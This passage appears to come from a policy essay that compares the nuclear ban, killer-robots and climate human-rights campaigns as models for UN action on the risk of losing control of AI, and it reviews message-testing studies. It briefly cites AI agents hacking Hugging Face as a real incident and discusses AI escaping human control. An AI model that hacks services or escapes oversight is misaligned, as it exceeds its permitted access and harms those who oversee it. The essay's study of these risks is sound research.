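| | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Climate change |
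|---|---|---|---|
| Old description | Deterrence between rival powers | A promising military technology | Emissions, temperatures and the cost of cutting them |
| New description | Suffering that no emergency service could relieve | Machines that decide who dies | Harm to people's lives, homes and health |
| Start | 2010 | 2013 | 2005 |
| Main result by late 2026 | A treaty banning the weapons (2017) | A mandate to draft a text that may not bind anyone (2026) | An advisory opinion from the UN's main court (2025) |
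| Time taken | 7 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| Notable states outside or opposed | All nine nuclear-armed states | United States, Russia, Israel | United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia |

### Nuclear weapons

Governments long discussed nuclear weapons mainly as a matter of deterrence, which left most of them with little to say because they had no nuclear weapons. In April 2010 Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told diplomats in Geneva that nobody could adequately help the survivors of a nuclear attack. A month later the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a text expressing concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of the weapons.

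The phrase did not commit the nuclear powers to anything, but it gave other governments an agreed starting point. Switzerland delivered a statement on the subject for 16 states in 2012, and by 2015 Austria was delivering one for 159. Norway hosted 127 governments at a conference in Oslo in March 2013, Mexico hosted 146 in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria hosted 158 in Vienna in December 2014. Speakers at the conferences included doctors, relief workers and survivors of nuclear bombings and tests. The five permanent members of the Security Council stayed away from Oslo and Nayarit, but the United States and the United Kingdom attended the Vienna conference.

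The new subject changed who counted as an expert. An official from a small country could not easily argue with an American strategist about nuclear second strikes, but she could ask as well as anyone how many burns patients the hospitals in her capital could treat.

Austria pledged in Vienna to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and 127 governments eventually endorsed the pledge. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in 2021 and bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

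The campaign used humanitarian language, which is not quite the same as human rights language. Campaigners talked about injuries and relief, and they did not have to show that any state had violated anybody's rights. Governments also included "human survival" and the health of "current and future generations" in the preamble, so both phrases are now in a binding treaty. People worried about AI could adapt the Red Cross's question and ask which hospitals would cope if somebody used AI to make and release a new virus, and who could send help if nobody could stop the AI system itself.

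Melissa Parke reports in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026) that 101 states had signed or joined the treaty by December 2026. She heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the treaty. The members had just held their first review conference in New York, where they agreed on a voluntary mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

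Members of the nuclear ban treaty condemned the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence in a joint declaration at their first review conference, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also expressed alarm that states were relying more on deterrence and modernising their arsenals. Nine years after the vote to adopt the treaty, no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined it.

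### Autonomous weapons

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN's independent investigator of unlawful killings. In 2013 he reported to the Human Rights Council on weapons that could choose and attack targets without a human decision. Until then, military planners had mostly discussed the accuracy of such weapons and the soldiers they might save. Heyns asked whether a machine should have the power to kill a person at all, even if it picked only lawful targets. He called on states to suspend testing, production and use until they agreed on rules. That April, a group of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London.

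Hardly any of these weapons existed yet, so the campaigners had almost no victims to bring to meetings. Their campaign is therefore the closest precedent for warnings about losing control of AI.

They got a hearing quickly. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an arms treaty from 1980, agreed to discuss the subject. Heyns had used the right to life to raise the problem, but diplomats then took it to a forum that works by consensus, where any member, including every military power, can block a decision. Løvold (2026) pointed out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the CCW's most recent protocol dates from 2003.

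Supporters turned to the General Assembly to show how isolated the opponents were. In November 2023 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution that asked the Secretary-General for a report. Løvold reported that on 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. Supporters lost almost no votes even though they had asked for much more. The exception was the United States, which voted yes in 2023 but joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in voting no in 2026.

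Three weeks later the CCW met in Geneva. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had wanted a draft treaty in 2027, and a Peruvian ambassador had proposed one by 2028. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), powers including the United States and Russia blocked any mandate to negotiate a treaty. Experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be legally binding.

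The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 of the 128 CCW members as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one. The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. In 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president had jointly asked for a treaty by the end of 2026.

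### Climate change

Governments first treated climate change as a technical and economic problem, arguing over greenhouse gas concentrations, targets and who would pay. In December 2005 Sheila Watt-Cloutier, who led an international Inuit organisation, and 62 other Inuit from Canada and Alaska petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. They said US emissions violated their rights by melting the ice on which they hunted and travelled. In 2006 the Commission declined to take up the petition, but it invited the petitioners to a hearing the next year.

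In November 2007, small island states met in the Maldives and adopted the Malé Declaration, in which they said that climate change had "clear and immediate implications" for human rights. The Human Rights Council then asked OHCHR to study the subject. In 2009 OHCHR agreed that climate change harmed people's enjoyment of their rights but doubted that this would easily count as a violation, because it was hard to trace a particular harm to a particular country's emissions. Lawyers would raise a similar objection to a rights claim about AI.

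After another 13 years, in July 2022, the General Assembly voted 161 to none to recognise a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. Eight states abstained, including China and Russia, while the United States voted in favour.

In 2019 a group of law students from Pacific islands began a campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice. They persuaded the government of Vanuatu, which persuaded the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, and the Assembly did so without a vote in 2023. States and organisations submitted 91 written statements, a record for such proceedings, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). The opinion the Court gave in July 2025 was only its fifth unanimous advisory opinion, though judges attached 12 separate opinions, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025,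 Obligations of States*.

### What the Court said about rights and future generations

The International Court of Justice counted the ICCPR and other core human rights treaties among the law most directly relevant to climate change. It said people need a healthy environment to enjoy their other rights, and that climate change can impair the right to life. It did not say whether the right to a healthy environment already binds every state as customary law, and it did not give individuals a new way to complain. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that whether a person can hold a state responsible depends on the treaty. Complainants therefore still have to meet the victim requirement.

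The Court's passage on future generations resembles the 2024 Declaration in that it refers to their interests rather than their rights. The Court told states to have "due regard for the interests of future generations" when they carry out their climate obligations. Fry, Tuvalu's ambassador for climate change, quotes the Court's description of present generations as "trustees of humanity".

They also limited the principle to helping interpret obligations that states already have. *What the ICJ’s historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (2025) argues that the Court turned a moral aspiration into a legal requirement. That fairly describes the duties to prevent harm and to cooperate, but states would owe those duties even if nobody mentioned future generations.

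"Due regard" could still become useful. The legal scholar Foster, in *Due Regard for Future Generations*, suggests that it may require states to analyse the interests of those they owe it to. If courts agree, a minister who approves a risky project might have to show that officials had considered the effects on later generations. The duty would be modest, but courts could check whether the minister had met it, which they cannot do with the Declaration.

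For AI, the passages on due diligence matter more than either of these. The Court said that states must use all means reasonably available to prevent significant harm to the environment, including risk assessments and, if necessary, precautionary measures. A state may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. This duty is very close to the one Druzin and colleagues want states to accept for AI developers, and the Court traced it partly to *Corfu Channel*, a non-environmental case about mines in a strait.

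But the duty the Court was interpreting does concern the environment, and the judges chose a "stringent" standard because the risk to the climate was "indisputably established". Nobody can say that about the risk of losing control of AI. The Court also called climate change an "urgent and existential threat", so international judges will use the word "existential", at least when decades of research support them.

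### What states have done with the opinion

In May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. According to a UN News report republished by allAfrica (2026), the resolution calls on states to avoid significant damage to the climate, keep their existing pledges and protect the rights to life and health in their climate policies. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it.

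The United States had pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution, according to Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026). The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* reported that China voted for it and that the Secretary-General must report on compliance for the session that opens in September 2027. According to Internazionale, courts have begun to cite the opinion, including in a ruling that the Dutch government was not doing enough to protect the people of the Dutch Caribbean island of Bonaire.

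In the 20 years after a commission declined to take up the Inuit's case, campaigners obtained a recognised right, a unanimous opinion and at least one domestic judgment that relied on it. So far, none of this appears to have led a large emitter to burn less coal.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Identifiable victims greatly helped two of these campaigns. Survivors of Hiroshima and of nuclear tests could describe what had happened to them, and islanders could point to flooded graves. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no survivors to testify. An advocate could invite victims of other AI harms, such as fraud, but delegates would then reasonably expect the proposal to address those harms. The autonomous weapons campaign suggests that a danger can get a hearing without victims, although that campaign has not obtained a treaty.

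The science of AI risk is further behind than that of nuclear weapons or climate change. Nobody disputes what a nuclear warhead does to a city. On climate, the judges relied mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments set up that panel in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990, 35 years before the opinion. The UN's scientific panel on AI dates only from 2025. It may quickly establish whether AI helps novices make pathogens, but whether a future system would escape control is harder to establish.

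Advocates could build a bloc of willing states. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico were among the main sponsors of the 2016 resolution that started the nuclear negotiations, and all four belong to the group of seven states that pushed for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their diplomats know how to assemble a majority, and none of the four is home to a frontier AI company. No such group seems to exist yet for loss of control over AI, and these four governments would be the obvious ones to approach.

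The small island states had a motive that would be hard to reproduce for AI, because rising seas threatened them first, while no country is especially exposed to extinction by AI. But many countries have no say in whether companies elsewhere build dangerous systems, and non-nuclear states resented a similar lack of say over nuclear weapons.

The nuclear campaign managed without a court that had jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice in 2014. Only three had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the judges dismissed those cases because they found no legal dispute between the parties. An advisory opinion avoids this problem, because the General Assembly can request one by majority vote and neither the United States nor China can veto the request.

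That makes a court the easiest of the four conditions for AI to meet, at least in principle. Finding the majority might be harder, given how the Assembly's Second Committee split on AI governance in November 2026. Asking the court before the science is ready would also be risky, because governments would quote an unfavourable answer for years.

The voting rule may explain more than any of these conditions. Nuclear campaigners won one sentence from the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who decide by consensus. They then took the same message to the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, and a treaty was adopted about seven months after the vote to start negotiations. The campaign on autonomous weapons had a similar majority but stayed in the CCW, which also requires consensus. Its supporters could now go to the General Assembly too, and would probably get a treaty that the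 United States, Russia and Israel would not join.

### The proposal to copy the climate route

The idea of applying the climate strategy to catastrophic risks dates back to at least December 2022, when *Would it make sense to use human rights law against catastrophic risks* (Ramiro, 2022) raised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss such risks. By then the Assembly had recognised the right to a healthy environment but had not yet asked the Court for an opinion. The post asked about the spread of weapons of mass destruction and about risky research, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and AI came up only in the replies.

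Ramiro conceded that the UN resolutions had no "teeth" but thought they drew attention to a problem and gave lawyers something to cite. The example in Ramiro's post was Brazil, where the Supreme Court had just ruled that the Paris Agreement on climate change counts as a human rights treaty and therefore ranks above ordinary laws. The Dutch ruling on Bonaire is a later example.

Tom Henry replied that people would find it harder to focus on the most important rights if everything became a human rights issue. Ramiro partly agreed, but asked why a serious risk of nuclear catastrophe should not count as a human rights issue when a failure to deter torture does. The size of the harm could not explain the difference, so Ramiro asked whether the probability did. Nobody in the thread answered, although most of the legal argument about AI depends on this question.

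Another commenter, Sabs, wrote a fictional BBC News story set in 2029. In it, a British residents' group stops a chip factory by persuading a judge that planners ignored the existential risk from the advanced AI its chips might make possible. The ruling delays the project by at least five years, just as war threatens Taiwan's chip factories. Sabs predicted that people would "relentlessly" abuse any right not to die from AI to block development.

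Ramiro accepted that abuse was a real risk but doubted that courts were that powerful or daring. Judges might rule against a kind of research whose dangers they understood, especially if it had already hurt someone, but not against technology in general. The German judges' caution in the collider case supports this. Such abuse is more plausible in domestic planning law, where a judge can send a decision back because officials left something out, without deciding whether the danger is real. An advocate can reduce that risk by asking for a specific duty, such as testing models before release, rather than a general right that anybody could use against any building.

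### Norms without the powerful

All three campaigns changed what most governments say, but largely not what the strongest ones do. This is a more serious problem for AI than for climate change. The United States and China produce about two-fifths of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so action by everyone else would still help a great deal. But they dominate AI computing power about as thoroughly as the United States and Russia dominate the world's stock of nuclear warheads. In this respect the nuclear treaty, which has not removed any warheads, is the better guide to what an AI agreement without the leading powers would achieve.

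States other than the United States and China have more leverage over AI than non-nuclear states have over warheads, because AI developers depend on Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese suppliers. If a norm took hold in those countries, it might affect AI development in California. But their governments would have to be willing to anger Washington, and so far they have mostly restricted exports at its request.

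A powerful state can also change its position. The United States voted for the right to a healthy environment in 2022 and for the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, then opposed the follow-up texts in 2026. The more obvious explanation is that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden, though the later texts also went further. China moved the other way on climate, from abstaining in 2022 to voting yes in 2026. A campaign that has a text ready when a sympathetic government takes office can move quickly and is less likely to miss the chance.

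Talk of harm to people has also influenced nuclear powers at least once. Around 1960, scientists found radioactive strontium from bomb tests in American children's teeth. Public alarm about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up atmospheric tests. But the children lived in one of the countries doing the testing, the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened both superpowers, and the treaty still allowed underground tests. This gives advocates a reason to tell American and Chinese officials what AI could do to people in their own countries.

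None of these replies addresses how long campaigns take. The nuclear campaign, the quickest of the three, took seven years to get a treaty. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it would double 12 to 21 times in seven years.

### What three cases cannot prove

While the campaigns were changing their language, they also raised money, hired staff, found friendly governments and moved between forums. Nobody can know what would have happened from 2010 to 2017 if the Red Cross had stayed silent and everything else had been the same. The humanitarian language may have won over the 122 states that voted for the nuclear treaty. But most of those states had supported disarmament resolutions long before 2010, so they may have wanted a ban for decades and welcomed any language that let them proceed without the nuclear powers.

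The three cases are also not fully independent. Some of the same organisations and governments worked on both weapons campaigns, and both campaigns learned from the 1997 treaty that banned landmines. If the campaigns succeeded because these people were skilled, comparing the cases would overstate the effect of their language.

These campaigns are also well known because they achieved something, so a fair test would include forgotten attempts. In 2016, for example, the General Assembly adopted a Declaration on the Right to Peace, which treated war as a human rights problem and had no visible effect on any war. A researcher who collected every such attempt since 1945, including those that never reached a vote, could estimate how often a change of language is followed by a change of policy. An advocate can learn from the famous cases alone which routes exist and roughly how long they take, but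 not how likely they are to succeed.

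## What experiments and surveys show about each description

Unlike a campaign, an experiment can isolate the effect of a message by giving different versions to randomly chosen people and keeping everything else the same. Several teams have tested warnings about AI this way, but none tested an appeal to the right to life or to the Declaration on Future Generations. The evidence on those appeals comes from studies of other subjects, such as drone strikes, nuclear weapons and climate change. Most participants were members of the public, and many were American or British.

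### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some civil society groups say that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. If they are right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first (3,000 people) and third (4,800) were in the United States, and the second had 1,500 American and 1,500 British participants.

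People read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

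The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small, about 6 or 7% of the scale. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

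One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, which had a larger sample, Hoes and Gilardi found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily have been chance. All groups in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

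This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have to divide limited staff, money and meeting time. A delegate can worry equally about biased software and engineered pandemics and still have only one afternoon to negotiate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people describe AI, treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Hoes also qualified her claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

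*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms. For the claim to hold, the talk would have to cause something, such as more investment in AI, that then draws attention away from those harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the worry followed.

Surveys of Americans and Britons also cannot answer an objection from the global South. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy countries call existential risk the most important risk, and cites misinformation in Kenya as a harm that has already happened. A Kenyan delegate who shares this view may believe both dangers are real and still object to the order in which rich countries deal with them.

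### Which warnings make people want to act

Many Americans already think AI could destroy humanity. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would do so, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become impossible to control (SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026)). In another poll in September 2026, after the warnings from inside Anthropic, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026)). The pollsters asked different questions, so these figures do not establish a trend. They do suggest that advocates find it easier to convince people of the danger than to get them to act on it.

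*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times over, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. Young adults were a little more receptive to existential risk, ranking it fourth of the six themes.

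The weapons theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The Trump administration's diplomats might therefore listen more readily to a warning about engineered pathogens than to one about extinction. The argument about pathogens is also stronger under Article 6 than the argument about extinction.

This kind of test has two weaknesses. A ranking has to put one message last even if all 18 work, and people are poor judges of what would move them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a field trial of climate advertisements, run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People had said they would respond best to gentle, polite messages, but according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, the best results came from urging people to act and showing them the damage.

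A British trial avoided the first weakness by having different people read about different harms. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the research group Social Change Lab tested 3,467 British adults in March 2026 and scored how willing each harm made them to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scale is relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

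The same post reports that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and attributes the figures to surveys by the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and Scala work at Seismic, yet their paper describes such concern as steady at around 60%. Different survey questions might explain the gap, but an advocate should check the reported fall before quoting it.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who opposes much AI regulation, sees tests like these as a reason for distrust. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, despite deeply disagreeing with them, but objected to groups that survey the public to find messages that will turn it against AI. His criticism could also apply to a campaigner who fears loss of control and talks about Article 6 only because it is well received in Geneva. A campaigner who has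 made the full legal argument, including its weak points, can answer this criticism better than one who has only used its language.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then describing the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and finally turning to catastrophe. This order worked with conservative and liberal men and women, though focus groups are small and can't show how large an effect is. The hacking also gives listeners a real event that connects the present to the future. Earlier message tests could not use it because it had not happened yet.

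A long discussion may persuade people of extinction risk more than a sentence or a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Sixty percent of newcomers to the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, whereas 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group.

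### Tests of human rights language

Research on human rights appeals gives advocates of the right to life some encouragement and one serious problem.

In *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*, Kreps and Wallace (2016) gave Americans different criticisms of their government's drone strikes. Saying that the strikes broke international law reduced support more than saying that they did not work. So a legal argument can matter to the public even in a country that often resists international law. But the government carried out the strikes itself, and people may judge it less harshly for failing to inspect an AI company.

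In *Human Rights Organizations as Agents of Change*, McEntire, Leiby and Krain (2015) compared versions of a campaign against sleep deprivation as a form of abuse. One version told a person's story, one gave information and one urged people to act. The personal story was the most effective. A campaign about AI and extinction has no victim whose story it can tell, so it might lack the feature that makes human rights campaigns persuasive, even if it calls something a human rights violation. Because all the versions were about human rights, the experiment can't show whether calling a danger a rights violation helps.

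Most message tests leave out the counterarguments that opponents will make. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons surveyed 1,219 Americans for *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022). Most supported the treaty when they heard no argument against it, but support fell when they read objections like those the US government makes.

Opinion on AI follows a similar pattern. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, paired most policies with the strongest objection to them. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on the wording, and was lowest for national security tests of the most capable models. When the institute asked, without giving an objection, whether Congress should ensure that the risk of losing control of AI is addressed, 84% agreed. People tend to agree with statements that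 nobody contradicts, so 59% to 78% is a better guide to how much support would survive a debate.

### Tests of appeals to future generations

The largest test of an appeal to future generations on climate change found a small effect. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased support for climate policies by 2.6 percentage points, more than any of the other ten. None of the approaches got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

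Asking people how they want to be remembered may also work. In *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015), Zaval, Markowitz and Weber asked some Americans to write a short essay on that question. Those who did chose to give an environmental charity more of a cash prize they might win than people who had not written one.

Reading an appeal to future generations seems to have less effect than writing one. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 people read either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from an imaginary person or child in the future. The letters did no better than the report at raising support for climate policy or donations to a reforestation charity. UN delegates usually read or hear such appeals and seldom have to write them. An advocate could use writing, the more promising technique, by asking delegates to draft a paragraph of their own for the 2028 review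 of the Declaration.

Future-generations language may be more useful for explaining why extinction is worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people in the United States and Britain to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They asked which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. With no further guidance, about a quarter of people chose the step from 80% to 100%. About half chose it when asked to think about the long-term consequences, and more than three-quarters did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future.

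Most people think first of those who die. The right to life fits this way of thinking, and appealing to it is enough for an advocate who wants governments to prevent mass deaths. An advocate who thinks permanence matters most has to mention the future, and may also have to say that it could be good.

For *Protecting Future Generations*, Martínez and Winter (2021) surveyed 516 legal academics in the English-speaking world. On average, respondents thought the law should protect future generations far more than it does, and they saw plausible ways to give at least some future people standing in court. People who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the result suggests that governments removed the word "rights" from the Declaration more for political reasons than because of any legal consensus that such rights make no sense.

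### Why diplomats may react differently

None of these studies tested diplomats or UN staff, and the nearest evidence concerns other officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, which measured opinions but did not compare messages. In Britain, more than 100 lawmakers have backed a statement that AI "threatens human extinction", according to *Sign our open statement* by ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbied many of them directly. Their support shows that the word "extinction" does not put off every politician, even though it came last with the public. Nobody knows how many would have signed a version about human rights.

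Officials may react to arguments much as other people do. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public. The differences were smaller than political scientists tend to assume, and many came from characteristics such as the elites' age, sex and education.

But the officials in such experiments speak for themselves, while a diplomat in a negotiation usually follows a foreign ministry's instructions about which words to accept. She may have to vote against a paragraph that she finds convincing. She can't act on a proposal she likes as quickly as a voter can sign a petition, because she has to persuade a department at home. That department may have to consult the ministries for trade, defence and justice, and perhaps other members of a bloc such as the EU or the G77.

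A member of the public decides whether a sentence about the right to life sounds right, while a ministry's lawyer thinks about precedent and asks what else the government would have to accept if it agreed. If a resolution says that states must protect life from companies' future AI systems, another government could quote it next year in a dispute about arms exports or pollution. Legal language can therefore reassure a cautious delegate, because her government has accepted the same words before, and alarm the lawyer for the same reason.

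Diplomats who specialise in AI will also have heard the arguments many times. At the Harvard event, the people who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. A good message may therefore do more to persuade a delegate from a small mission who covers AI along with six other topics than to persuade the American or Chinese expert.

Public opinion can still influence the UN indirectly, when voters press their own government and it changes its instructions to its diplomats. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for something like this. They argue that anger about jobs or children could lead to independent audits and safety tests that would also help prevent catastrophe, though they admit it might lead only to age limits for chatbots. But governments can ignore even a large majority. A 2020 study by Baron, Gibbons and Herzog found that about three-quarters of Japanese people wanted their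 country to join the nuclear ban treaty, which it still has not done.

### An experiment with diplomats

A researcher could test the three descriptions on the diplomats who handle AI at missions in New York and Geneva, and on the officials at home who write their instructions. All of them would read the same opening:

> Advanced AI could escape human control or help someone kill millions of people. Governments should require independent tests before companies release the most powerful systems.

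They would then read one of three reasons, chosen at random:

- **Risk.** No government could protect its own people once such a disaster had begun.
- **Right to life.** Article 6 of the ICCPR requires states to protect life from reasonably foreseeable threats.
- **Future generations.** In 2024 governments pledged to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations.

The danger and the request have to be the same in every version, since otherwise nobody could tell whether diplomats were reacting to the reason or to a weaker demand. Because colleagues talk to each other, everyone from one country should get the same version.

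The main question should resemble a decision that diplomats make at work. Participants would say whether they would recommend that their government co-sponsor the paragraph, accept it, ask for changes or oppose it, and then what they expected their government to decide. If a message changed only the first answer, it would have persuaded the diplomats but not, in their view, their governments. Participants could also cross out any words they would not accept and describe the danger in their own words, to show how they understood it. Finally, they would read an opponent's reply and answer the main question again.

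The biggest difficulty is the small number of countries. Even if all 193 UN members took part, each message would go to only about 64. A study of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points in the share of countries whose officials would support the paragraph, but it would probably miss an effect as small as the one from writing letters about climate change. It also could not show how the United States or China reacts to each description, since each country would see only one. For those two, a researcher would do better to interview former negotiators, who no longer have to follow instructions.
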